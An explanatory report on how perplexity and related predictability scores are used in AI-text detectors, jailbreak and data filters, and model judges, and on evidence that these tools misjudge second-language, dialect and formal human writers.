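# Perplexity-based oversight signals and the writers they misjudge

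## What perplexity measures and how oversight systems use it

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Engineers use it mainly to compare models, since the model with the lower perplexity on unseen text is the better predictor. Oversight systems keep the model fixed and use perplexity to judge the text. Detectors of AI-written text treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote it. Security filters treat high perplexity as a sign of an attack, and data-quality filters treat it as a sign of garbage text. Models that grade text tend to give better marks to writing that is predictable to them.

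Much of the text that passes through these systems is written by people, whose writing varies in predictability. Someone writing in a second language, a lawyer drafting a standard clause and a speaker of African American English (AAE) may produce text with quite different perplexity scores. Researchers disagree about which of these writers a given system misjudges, how often, and whether perplexity is the cause.

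### From tokens to one number

A language model works on tokens, the units into which a program called a tokeniser cuts a text. Common words are often single tokens; rarer words fall into several pieces. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and the less probable the token, the higher its surprisal. Perplexity is the average surprisal over all N tokens, with the logarithm undone at the end:

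perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of an invented sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. In natural logarithms, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The average is 1.04, and exp(1.04) gives a perplexity of 2.83. If the writer instead ends the sentence with an unexpected dialect spelling, such as "den" for "then", and the last probability drops to 0.01, that token's surprisal is 4.61 and the average rises to 1.84. The perplexity more than doubles to 6.32, although the meaning is the same.

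The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes perplexity as a weighted average of the number of ways a text could continue. If a model gives equal probability to three colour words, any sequence of those words has a perplexity of 3. A score of 2.83 therefore means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens.

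Some studies skip the last step and report the average surprisal, which they call entropy. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), a study of detectors for Czech, does this because the average roughly follows a bell curve. Average surprisal and perplexity rank texts in the same order. In its stricter sense, entropy is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which token the writer picks.

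A companion measure, burstiness, is how much perplexity varies across a document. It comes from GPTZero, whose detector drew half a million users in its first week in January 2023, according to Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*. The company dropped both measures that autumn.

### One text, many perplexities

A text's perplexity depends on the reference model, the model whose probabilities go into the formula. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored the same held-out articles with each. The model that used only word frequencies gave a perplexity of 962. The one that also used the preceding word gave 170, and the one that used the preceding two words gave 109.

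The gap persists with the models that detectors use. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) scored human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Under GPT-2 Small, the median perplexity was 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT answers. Under GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, the medians were 26.4 and 6.4. A detector with a cut-off of 30 would clear the typical human answer with the small model and flag it with the large one. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* still gives an old rule of thumb that a text scoring above 85 is more likely than not to have a human author. More than half of these human answers score below 85 under GPT-2 Small. This doesn't prove the rule was wrong for GPTZero's own model, but it shows that a cut-off is useful only with the model it came from.

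Even with the reference model fixed, several other things affect the score, including the text's length, although the formula divides by N. The odd spelling in the four-token example multiplied the perplexity by 2.24, but a single such swap in a 400-token essay would raise it by less than 1%. The scores of short texts therefore vary more. A longer essay does not dilute the effect of dialect that appears in every sentence.

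Perplexity also depends on the context the model is given. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict because little comes before them, so Al Ali and colleagues left the first 50 out of their averages. Researchers must also choose whether to show the model the question that a text answers. Baidya and colleagues scored each answer alone, which is how a detector usually receives it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of how similar different models' outputs are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) computed the perplexity of a response given the user's query. Both procedures are legitimate, but they give different values for the same text.

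Topic and genre can change the score as much as authorship does. In the Czech study, the average surprisal of human writing was 3.30 for a general corpus, 2.82 for online news, 2.4 for Wikipedia and 2.34 for thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Text that GPT-4o produced in imitation of the general corpus averaged 2.14, so the human abstracts scored much closer to that machine text than to the general human corpus. The gap was clear within a single genre, with GPT-4o's Wikipedia articles averaging 1.67 against 2.4 for the human ones, but problems arise when one cut-off is applied to several genres.

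Tokenisation is the least visible influence. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gives the example of "building", which may be a single token, while the same word without its final g may split into three. Splitting a word can lower the average, because the later pieces are usually easy to predict from the first. *Ask a Local* (2025) gives this as a reason not to compare averages across models that split words differently. However, Al Ali and colleagues noticed that the later pieces of misspelt words stay improbable too, which matters for human writers. The tokeniser also does not fully explain the gap between AAE and standard English, which persisted when Yang made models process text character by character.

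*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that tokenisation affected measured perplexity by up to 21.6% across 19 models. The usual correction is bits per byte, which divides the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the raw text instead of the number of tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is not directly comparable across tokenisers, although *Objective vs. Search* (2026) treats it as if it were. They tested untrained models, which give every token the same probability, and found that bits per byte still ranked some above others. On English web text, the model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. An operator who changes an oversight system's reference model therefore has to set a new cut-off, because converting the old one to a different unit is not enough.

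### Three uses in two directions

| Use | Typical material | Direction | Human writers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector | Essays, articles, applications | Flags low perplexity | Those whose prose is predictable to the model |
| Perplexity filter | Prompts to a chatbot, documents for a training set | Flags or discards high perplexity | Those whose prose is surprising to the model |
| Reward model or model judge | Candidate answers, graded work | Tends to reward low perplexity | Those whose prose is surprising to the model |

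Of the three, filters use perplexity most explicitly. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes a software library that checks prompts against perplexity thresholds, on the reasoning that attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules typically raise perplexity. Its reference model, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, is gpt2-large, from a 2019 model family. Filters are also used to clean data. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports discarding scanned documents above a perplexity threshold because high perplexity was associated with garbled scans. Some filters remove both extremes. *SynthCoder* (2025) reports dropping the 5% of code samples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest, the latter because the model had already learned them.

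Graders include reward models and model judges. A reward model learns from preference judgements to score responses, and its scores then steer the training of other models. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. Neither normally calculates perplexity, so the table records only a tendency to favour low-perplexity text, and the direct evidence for it comes mostly from judges. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that the summaries GPT-4 rated highest had lower perplexity than those human experts rated highest. In comparisons of answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which accounts for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation.

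Detectors flag text with low perplexity and filters stop text with high perplexity, and this difference matters more for human writers than any detail of the formula. Suppose a detector and a filter both have a cut-off of 4. The detector flags the standard version of the invented sentence, at 2.83, while the filter stops the dialect version, at 6.32. A grader that favours predictable text would also mark the dialect version down. Which kind of writer is misjudged can therefore depend on how the statistic is used. Advice that protects someone from a detector, such as choosing less expected words, may expose the same person to a filter or lower their marks from a grader.

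### Thresholds and error rates

To turn a perplexity score into a verdict, somebody has to set a threshold. In an invented example, four human texts have perplexities of 12, 20, 30 and 45, and four machine texts have perplexities of 8, 10, 15 and 25. A detector that flags everything below 18 catches three of the four machine texts, a true positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the four human texts, a false positive rate of 25%. With the threshold lowered to 11, the detector flags no human texts but catches only half the machine texts. No threshold classifies all eight texts correctly, because the two groups' scores overlap.

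Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text is rated more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. In the example, the machine text has the lower perplexity in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

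Baidya and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93 for plain perplexity under five reference models. That is good separation, but their machine texts came only from ChatGPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, both far behind current models. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found weaker separation in a sample of 200 texts. Mean GPT-2 perplexity was 40.0 for human writing and 30.2 for machine writing, with standard deviations of 19.3 and 12.2, so many human texts score below the machine average.

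A high AUROC can also hide an unequal distribution of errors. Suppose the invented human texts at 12 and 20 come from one community of writers, and those at 30 and 45 from another. At a threshold of 18, the false positive rate is 50% for the first community and zero for the second, while the AUROC is still 0.81. An overall accuracy figure cannot reveal this difference, which is called over-flagging: a higher false positive rate for one group or genre of human writing than for another at the same threshold.

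Filters also have false positives, which are good texts that they stop or throw away. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project to build training data for Indian languages, set the cut-off for each language at the 80th percentile of perplexity in a set of clean, high-quality samples, so one in five of those samples lay above it. The team then raised the cut-off by hand for languages where it saw the filter rejecting good texts.

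### Four meanings of "model-like"

A detector infers machine authorship from predictability. Calling low-perplexity prose "model-like" makes that inference look stronger than it is, because the term combines four properties, and a text can have some without the others.

Perplexity measures only how predictable a text is, which is different from how repetitive it is. The machine texts in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* were more predictable than the human ones but harder to compress, whereas repetitive text compresses well. The paper suggests this is because models pick safe continuations from a wider vocabulary than people use.

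Formality and predictability are different properties. A nursery rhyme is informal but almost perfectly predictable, while a formal report full of rare technical terms may be less predictable. Formal genres do often have low perplexity, but this may be because the reference model has seen similar text. Al Ali and colleagues attribute the low scores of news and Wikipedia to the likely presence of such text in the model's training data.

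Any text can look predictable to a model that has seen it before, whoever wrote it. Jurafsky and Martin warn in their textbook that a model gives artificially high probability to passages that were in its training set. Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, notes that detectors built on these measures label the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. Emi's company sells a competing detector and has an interest in the point, but the textbook describes the same mechanism.

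Whether a model wrote a text is a fact about its origin, but machine-written text is often predictable, partly because models write alike. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same open-ended queries and found average similarities in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82. How predictable machine-written text is also depends on which model scores it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families score one another's answers. Their figures work out to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the scoring model's own family and about 4 for answers from the others.

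## How AI-text detectors turn predictability into a verdict

The simplest AI-text detectors use a reference model's probabilities without adjusting them and flag any text that is too predictable. Later designs first estimate how predictable the particular text should be and flag it only if it exceeds that level. The best-known commercial products now use classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing, and these classifiers don't calculate perplexity. The choice of method affects which human writers a detector flags.

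### Absolute scores

The most direct score is a text's average log-likelihood per token. This is its average surprisal with the sign reversed, so it ranks texts as perplexity does.

Log-rank uses each token's place in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely, instead of its probability. If the four tokens of a text rank first, third, first and fortieth, the natural logarithms of those ranks are 0, 1.10, 0 and 3.69, which average 1.20. A low average points towards machine authorship, because language models mostly generate tokens from near the top of the list.

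GLTR, a tool from 2019, sorts tokens into bands by how highly the model ranked them. In the same example, three tokens fall in the top ten and one falls between eleventh and hundredth. GLTR's developers built it as a visual aid that coloured each word by its band, but researchers now also turn the counts into a score, such as the share of tokens the model ranked first, which is half in this example.

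ZipPy, an open-source tool, replaces the language model with ordinary file compression. A compressor saves space by replacing a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier occurrence. ZipPy gives the compressor a sample of AI-written text, then adds the text being tested. If the added text compresses well, it shares many strings with the sample, and ZipPy labels it as AI-written. The method is fast, but it only detects repeated strings, so it is a crude proxy for predictability. Compressing a text on its own would instead measure repetition within that text.

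### The likelihood-ratio argument

None of these scores takes account of how likely a person would be to write the same text. In statistical theory, the best test compares two probabilities:

likelihood ratio = p(text | AI) / p(text | human)

A detector can divide the probability that a machine would write a text by the probability that a human would. If both probabilities are known, no other test catches more machine text at the same false positive rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). Smirnov (2026) points out in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that an absolute score keeps only a substitute for the machine probability, the text's probability under a reference model, and drops the human probability.

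The following invented figures show the consequence. Each is an average log-likelihood per token, so values closer to zero mean more predictable text.

| Text | As AI writing | As human writing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI essay | −2.3 | −2.7 | +0.4 |
| Formal human essay | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Informal human essay | −3.6 | −3.0 | −0.6 |

An absolute score uses only the first column of figures. With a cut-off of −2.5, it flags the AI essay and the formal human essay and clears the informal one. Any cut-off that flags the AI essay will also flag the formal essay, because the formal essay is the most predictable of the three. The last column gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio per token, and a cut-off of zero there flags only the AI essay. The formal essay is predictable as AI writing but even more predictable as human writing, because people who write formal essays use the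 same stock phrases.

Nobody knows the actual probability that an AI or a human would produce a given text, so a detector has to estimate both. It estimates the first with a reference model, although a different model may have written the text. The second is harder to estimate because it depends on which collection of human writing the detector uses. If that collection contains little prose by second-language writers, their essays will look improbable as human writing, and even a detector that uses the ratio of the two probabilities may flag them.

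### Normalised scores

DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are zero-shot detectors, which means they need no training on labelled human and AI texts. They use language models to work out how predictable a text should be, then compare its actual predictability with that baseline, rather than estimating the human probability directly.

DetectGPT, from 2023, compares a text with lightly rewritten copies of itself, in which a second model has replaced some of the words:

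score = log p(text) − average log p(rewritten copies)

Comparing a text with rewritten copies relies on the idea that a model's own output sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely. People don't choose their words that way, so some changes to their text raise its probability and others lower it. Suppose a machine text and a human text both have a total log-likelihood of −600. If rewritten copies of the machine text average −630 and those of the human text average −605, the scores are the average drops, 30 and 5. The original log-likelihoods alone could not tell the two texts apart. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the reference model has to score dozens of copies of every text.

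*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a way to skip the rewriting. At each position, the reference model already gives a probability to every possible token, so the detector can calculate the log-likelihood that an average pick would have had:

score = (log p(text) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the expected total log-likelihood of tokens sampled from the model's own predictions at each position in the text, and σ is the standard deviation of that total.

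This formula penalizes stock phrases less, as two examples show. After "on the other", a model might give "hand" a probability of 0.99 and some other word 0.01. Choosing "hand" yields a log-likelihood of −0.01 against an expected −0.06, which adds only 0.05 to the numerator. In a more open position, the model might give one word a probability of 0.4 and ten others 0.06 each. Choosing the favourite there yields −0.92 against an expected −2.05, which adds 1.14. Strong evidence of machine authorship therefore comes from repeatedly choosing the model's favourite word where other words were also plausible.

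Binoculars, introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), uses two closely related models:

score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Binoculars uses two language models. It divides the text's average surprisal under one of them by the log cross-perplexity, which is the average surprisal that one model's predictions, rather than the writer's actual words, would cause the other model at the same positions. A low score indicates AI. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that the division is meant to allow for words that are unlikely without a very specific prompt. Suppose an AI story written to an odd prompt has an average surprisal of 3.0 and a log cross-perplexity of 4.0, while a formal human essay has 2.0 for both. The scores are 0.75 and 1.0, so Binoculars ranks the story as more machine-like, whereas plain perplexity would rank the essay as more machine-like.

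### How the scores treat formal writing

Smirnov tested how often each score ranks a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one. Humans wrote both texts, so a neutral score would give 0.5.

| Score | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Absolute | 0.907 |
| GLTR (share of first choices) | Absolute | 0.870 |
| Log-likelihood | Absolute | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | Normalised | 0.454 |
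| Fast-DetectGPT | Normalised | 0.328 |

Log-rank scored the formal text as more machine-like about nine times in ten. Binoculars was close to neutral. Fast-DetectGPT scored the informal text as more machine-like about two times in three, so normalising can move the disadvantage from one kind of writer to another.

To check that the missing half of the ratio was responsible, Smirnov started from plain log-likelihood under GPT-2 and gradually restored a normalising term. The figure for formal student essays fell steadily from 0.78 to 0.51. That term came from the reference model's own predictions, which are not an estimate of how people write. In a test closer to the theory, Smirnov trained a copy of GPT-2 on human text and used its probabilities for the human side of the ratio. With the best weighting, the AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.992 for separating AI text from *New York Times* articles,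 and from 0.805 to 0.907 for separating it from student essays. However, Smirnov also found that detection was weaker for text from unfamiliar AI models.

### Where the cut-off goes

A detector's score ranks texts, but the cut-off determines how many it flags as AI-written. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces false positive rates from RAID, a large detection benchmark, for detectors whose scores run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance that an AI wrote the text. GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts with a cut-off of 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75 and only 0.05% at 0.95. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% at 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95, while Binoculars flagged none at 0.5.

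In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran detectors with their default settings on manuscripts by second-language academics. They found false positive rates near 100% for absolute scores and near zero for Binoculars. Part of that gap may come from the default cut-offs.

The usual remedy is calibration, in which the operator scores a collection of human texts and sets the cut-off so that only a chosen share, such as 5%, would be flagged. That rate holds for similar texts, but not necessarily for others. *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) set a cut-off for its own trained detector, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. The rate was 1.6% on its validation texts and 5.5% on texts of at most 192 words.

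### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns its own score from examples. Many open-source detectors start from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learned by filling in words hidden from ordinary text. RoBERTa turns a passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents it. Developers add a small final layer that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is AI-written:

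P(AI) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the vector, w holds the weights and b is a constant. The developers then train the model on thousands of texts labelled human or AI. The penalty for each text is −log P(AI) if an AI wrote it and −log(1 − P(AI)) if a person did, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights, and usually RoBERTa itself, to reduce the penalty.

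The classifier may come to depend on typicality even though no step in this process calculates the probability of the text. Typicality is how predictable a text is to a model, whether measured from the model's output probabilities or from its internal representation. RoBERTa learned to guess hidden words, so its vectors probably already contain information about how predictable a passage is. If the AI examples are more predictable than the human ones, the classifier can easily reduce the penalty by giving weight to that information.

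Smirnov's evidence supports this account for open-source detectors. Among texts of matched length, a fine-tuned detector's score had a correlation of −0.94 with a measure of typicality taken from the detector's own internal vectors. Perplexity under GPT-2 was no longer significantly related to the score. Someone who checks a flagged essay's perplexity with GPT-2 may therefore find nothing unusual, even if typicality caused the flag.

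Classifiers can pick up other signals too. Adam and colleagues warn that formatting differences between the human and AI training examples can mislead a detector. Pangram, a detection company, has looked for such signals inside its own detector. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) trained simple classifiers on the detector's internal vectors. These classifiers identified which of six model families had produced an AI text with up to 91% accuracy, although Pangram had never trained the detector for that task. Typicality alone is unlikely to explain this result, since Smirnov found that typicality identified the source model only slightly better than chance.

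However, a classifier may not use all the information it holds when it reaches a verdict. Masrour and colleagues could also use the internal vectors to distinguish human text, AI text and AI text disguised by "humaniser" tools with 98% accuracy, yet Pangram's final score was inconsistent on the disguised text. The verdict could therefore still depend largely on how typical the text is, despite the 91% figure.

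### What commercial detectors use in 2026

GPTZero no longer uses the perplexity measure it started with. Adam and colleagues describe its current system as a neural network trained on labelled text. It classifies each document as human, AI or mixed and gives every sentence its own probability of being AI-written. They chose it because it outperformed zero-shot methods on text resembling the training data. The team still uses perplexity in a minor way, when it disguises AI texts by swapping words to prepare the detector for evasion. It avoids swaps that raise perplexity much, so that the texts stay fluent. On its technology page, GPTZero calls the method "end-to-end deep learning" and says a separate model first estimates whether the writer is likely to be using a second language.

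Turnitin (2024) said in a white paper that it chose a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, over "hand-curated measures such as perplexity and burstiness". The system moved a window of about five to ten sentences through a document, one sentence at a time, and scored each window from 0 to 1. It then gave each sentence a weighted average of the scores of the windows containing it. If more than 20% of sentences passed a threshold, the system labelled the document as AI-generated.

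Turnitin changed the architecture of its English detector in October 2026. According to the company's FAQ, the new model scores each sentence in the context of the surrounding text. Turnitin also writes there that its classifiers "are trained to detect these differences in word probability". The company therefore expects predictability to be part of the signal its classifiers learn, although a classifier can learn it without calculating perplexity.

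Pangram has used a trained neural network since at least 2024. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a training procedure called hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors. The company searches large collections of human writing for texts that its classifier wrongly flags as AI-generated, has an AI write a counterpart to each on the same topic, and trains the classifier on both so that it cannot separate them by topic alone. Masrour and colleagues state that Pangram's main product is a language model adapted for classification, and write, "We do not use custom metrics like perplexity or burstiness." *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) also describes the newest version as based on deep learning.

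These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't fully check them. GPTZero, for example, keeps its architecture secret. The companies also have a commercial reason to distance themselves from a method with a reputation for bias. Still, the three accounts are consistent, and GPTZero's and Turnitin's are detailed enough to contradict a common description of detectors. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes GPTZero as a small classifier fed with GPT-2 perplexity and burstiness, and *DAMASHA* (2025) describes it similarly, but GPTZero had dropped those measures well over a year before either paper appeared.

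The general claim that "detectors measure perplexity" is therefore out of date. It remains roughly true of many open-source detectors, and researchers are still designing new likelihood-based ones, such as the zero-shot method in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026). The older ones perform much worse on text from newer models. On a benchmark built from early ChatGPT answers, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.995 for GLTR and 0.991 for Fast-DetectGPT. On text from four newer models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, GLTR fell to 0.424 and Fast-DetectGPT to 0.705, while Binoculars scored 0.452, where guessing would score 0.5. Adam and colleagues blame such failures on the old reference models that these detectors use.

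Trained detectors need recent examples to stay accurate on newer text. A RoBERTa classifier trained on early ChatGPT output scored only 0.386 on the newer text, while the two best trained detectors scored above 0.99. Researchers therefore cannot infer the false positive rates of GPTZero, Turnitin or Pangram from those of GLTR, Binoculars or an old RoBERTa model, and have to test the products themselves.

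## Second-language writers and AI-text detectors

Critics of AI-text detectors object most often that the tools wrongly flag people who write in a second language, known as L2 writers. Their usual explanation runs as follows:

1. L2 writing is more predictable to a language model than native writing, because L2 writers use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences.
2. Detectors treat predictability as a sign of machine authorship.
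3. Detectors therefore flag L2 writers more often than native writers.

The conclusion and the explanation need separate evidence. A detector could flag L2 writers more often because of some other trait of their prose, which would make the conclusion true but the explanation wrong. Both premises could also be true without any extra false positives, if the detector flagged only text far more predictable than either group writes.

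### The 2023 experiment

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of the argument in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They collected 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum and compared them with 88 essays by US eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14) from a 2012 essay-scoring competition. The team used seven detectors as they stood on 15 March 2023. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, lists these as Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, OpenAI, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT, and dates the TOEFL essays to 2020 or earlier.

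Every essay predates ChatGPT, so the team could treat every flag as a false positive. The published average false positive rate was 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the US ones. Even the detector that did best on the TOEFL essays flagged 48% of them. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays (19.8%), and only two went unflagged.

If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have wrongly flagged at most about 3% of the essays, given their average error rate of 61.3%. All seven flagged 18 essays, about six times as many, so something in those essays must have misled every detector. Liang and colleagues found that the 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

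To test whether vocabulary was responsible, the team had ChatGPT rewrite both sets of essays. For the TOEFL essays, the team asked for word choices closer to a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average false positive rate dropped from 61% to about 12%, with only one essay still flagged by all seven detectors. For the US essays, the team asked for simpler words, as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the share flagged rose from 5% to about 57%.

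The two rewrites are the study's best evidence about cause because each essay serves as its own control, but the first result is stronger. Detectors flagged the TOEFL essays far less often after ChatGPT rewrote them, so they were evidently responding more to the wording than to its origin. After the second rewrite, the US essays contained ChatGPT's wording, so some of the new flags may have been correct. ChatGPT may have changed the grammar as well as the vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of word choice.

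The same method also made AI-generated text harder to detect. ChatGPT wrote 31 college application essays, then revised them in more literary language. The detection rate fell from as high as 100% to at most 13%.

### How far the 2023 result reaches

The samples are small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, but chance cannot explain a gap of 56 percentage points. The margin of error is about ten points either way for the 61% rate, based on 91 essays, and about five points for the 5% rate, based on 88.

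A more serious problem is that all the L2 essays came from one Chinese website, so the sample covers mainly one first-language background and a single exam. Candidates for such exams often rehearse stock phrases, which would have low perplexity whoever wrote them. The US pupils were younger, answered different questions and had no English-proficiency test to pass. They may also have made more spelling mistakes, which raise perplexity. The comparison therefore does not separate second-language status from age, task and preparation. Native speakers who took the same test would be a better control group.

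The detectors are also old. Liang and colleagues note that most used GPT-2 as their underlying model, and GPTZero had not yet dropped its perplexity measure. The result describes the products of March 2023, though later work still cites it, including *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors.

More recent evidence on polishing suggests the opposite. It comes from letters to a dermatology journal from 2020 and 2024, written by authors in three non-English-speaking Asian countries and in the United States. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that detectors judged 97% to 100% of the original letters to be human, but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports that this happened regardless of the writers' language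 background.

Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more native-sounding vocabulary, while the dermatology team asked only for better readability. The genres and detectors also differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But Liang and colleagues had noted the irony that L2 writers might need AI tools to avoid being mistaken for AI, and anyone who used ChatGPT for that purpose on the dermatology letters would have been much more likely to be flagged.

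### Is second-language writing more predictable?

The first premise holds for the 2023 essays. Al Ali and colleagues rescored both sets with a newer reference model, Llama 3.2 1B, and found an average surprisal of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays (a perplexity of about 12) and 2.99 for the US essays (about 20).

Liang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, and the difference remained when the team controlled for review ratings. The p-values, 0.035 and 0.033, are just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Country is also a rough guide to first language. Du and Koga raise this objection to the dermatology study, since many researchers at US institutions grew up or trained elsewhere.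 Such mislabelling would more often blur a real difference than create a false one, so the abstracts modestly support the premise.

In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found the reverse. They compared 450 essays by L2 writers who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native schoolchildren. Average surprisal was 3.48 for the L2 writers and 3.19 for the native ones (perplexities of about 32 and 24), a difference far too large to be chance. They also compared 29 essays by advanced L2 writers with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18. The L2 average was again higher, at 2.97 against 2.85, but with so few essays the difference was not statistically significant.

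One proposed explanation is that a limited vocabulary makes second-language writing more predictable, while grammar and spelling mistakes make it less predictable.

Whether an L2 writer's text looks more or less predictable can depend on how many mistakes it contains. Suppose a hypothetical 100-token passage has an average surprisal of 3.0, and an L2 writer replaces ten unusual words with common ones, each lowering the total surprisal by 3. The average falls to 2.7. If the writer also makes five mistakes that each add 8 to the total, the average rises to 3.1, and the passage looks less predictable than the original. With two mistakes, the average is 2.86, and the passage looks more predictable than the original.

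If this account is right, a detector that uses plain perplexity is most likely to flag an L2 writer with a narrow vocabulary and few mistakes. A spellchecker could increase the risk by removing mistakes without widening the vocabulary.

Al Ali and colleagues suggest that errors outweigh vocabulary in Czech because its word endings are more complicated than those of English. That is plausible, but the two comparisons differ in more than language. The Czech essays come from a collection of learners' writing and the English ones from an exam-preparation setting, where people may have posted their more careful work. An English learner corpus full of mistakes might produce the same result as the Czech essays. Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on which L2 writers a researcher samples, so it is false as a general statement.

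### Does predictability cause the flags?

Even in the 2023 essays, predictability may not explain the whole gap. Al Ali and colleagues report average scores for both sets, with standard deviations of 0.39 for the TOEFL essays and 0.44 for the US ones. If the scores in each set followed a bell curve, a cut-off that flagged 5.1% of the US essays would flag about 28% of the TOEFL essays, but the real detectors flagged 61.3%. This calculation is rough, and the detectors' own reference models may have separated the two groups more sharply than Llama does.

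Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a newer commercial detector, on Liang's essays, and it flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the US ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with average surprisal (between 0 and 0.04), so the gap between the groups persisted even though the detector's scores did not follow perplexity.

Al Ali and colleagues present the fall from 61.3% to 23.1% as progress, but Plagramme was not among the original seven detectors, and they chose it because it had performed well in an informal survey. Liang's essays have also been public since 2023, so a detection company could have trained on them. A fresh set of TOEFL essays would be a fairer test.

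For Czech, the team tested three types of detector: a simple classifier that used word frequencies, a fine-tuned version of RobeCzech (a Czech RoBERTa model), and Plagramme. The table gives the percentage of human essays that each one flagged.

| Detector | L2 writers | Native schoolchildren | Advanced L2 writers | Native, aged 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 8.7 | 6.2 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
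| RobeCzech | 32.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Plagramme | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

None of the detectors consistently flagged L2 writers more often than native writers. The RobeCzech result is weak evidence about fairness in practice, because a detector that flags most essays by competent adults and older teenagers is unusable. Plagramme's figures are more useful, but they come from at most 100 essays per group. That is enough to rule out a gap as large as the one in English, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

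An earlier version of the RobeCzech detector appeared biased against L2 writers because of a formatting difference. It flagged 47.6% of the L2 essays and only 28.4% of the schoolchildren's, but the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on screen. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 57.6% of the schoolchildren's essays, a higher rate than for the L2 essays. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat rare characters as a sign of human writing. To reduce the problem, they added random characters to the training texts, and the table shows the figures for the resulting detector.

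Al Ali and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' scores correlated with average surprisal within the human texts and within the machine texts. The average correlations were in the expected direction but no stronger than 0.2. The researchers conclude that the detectors do not largely depend on perplexity.

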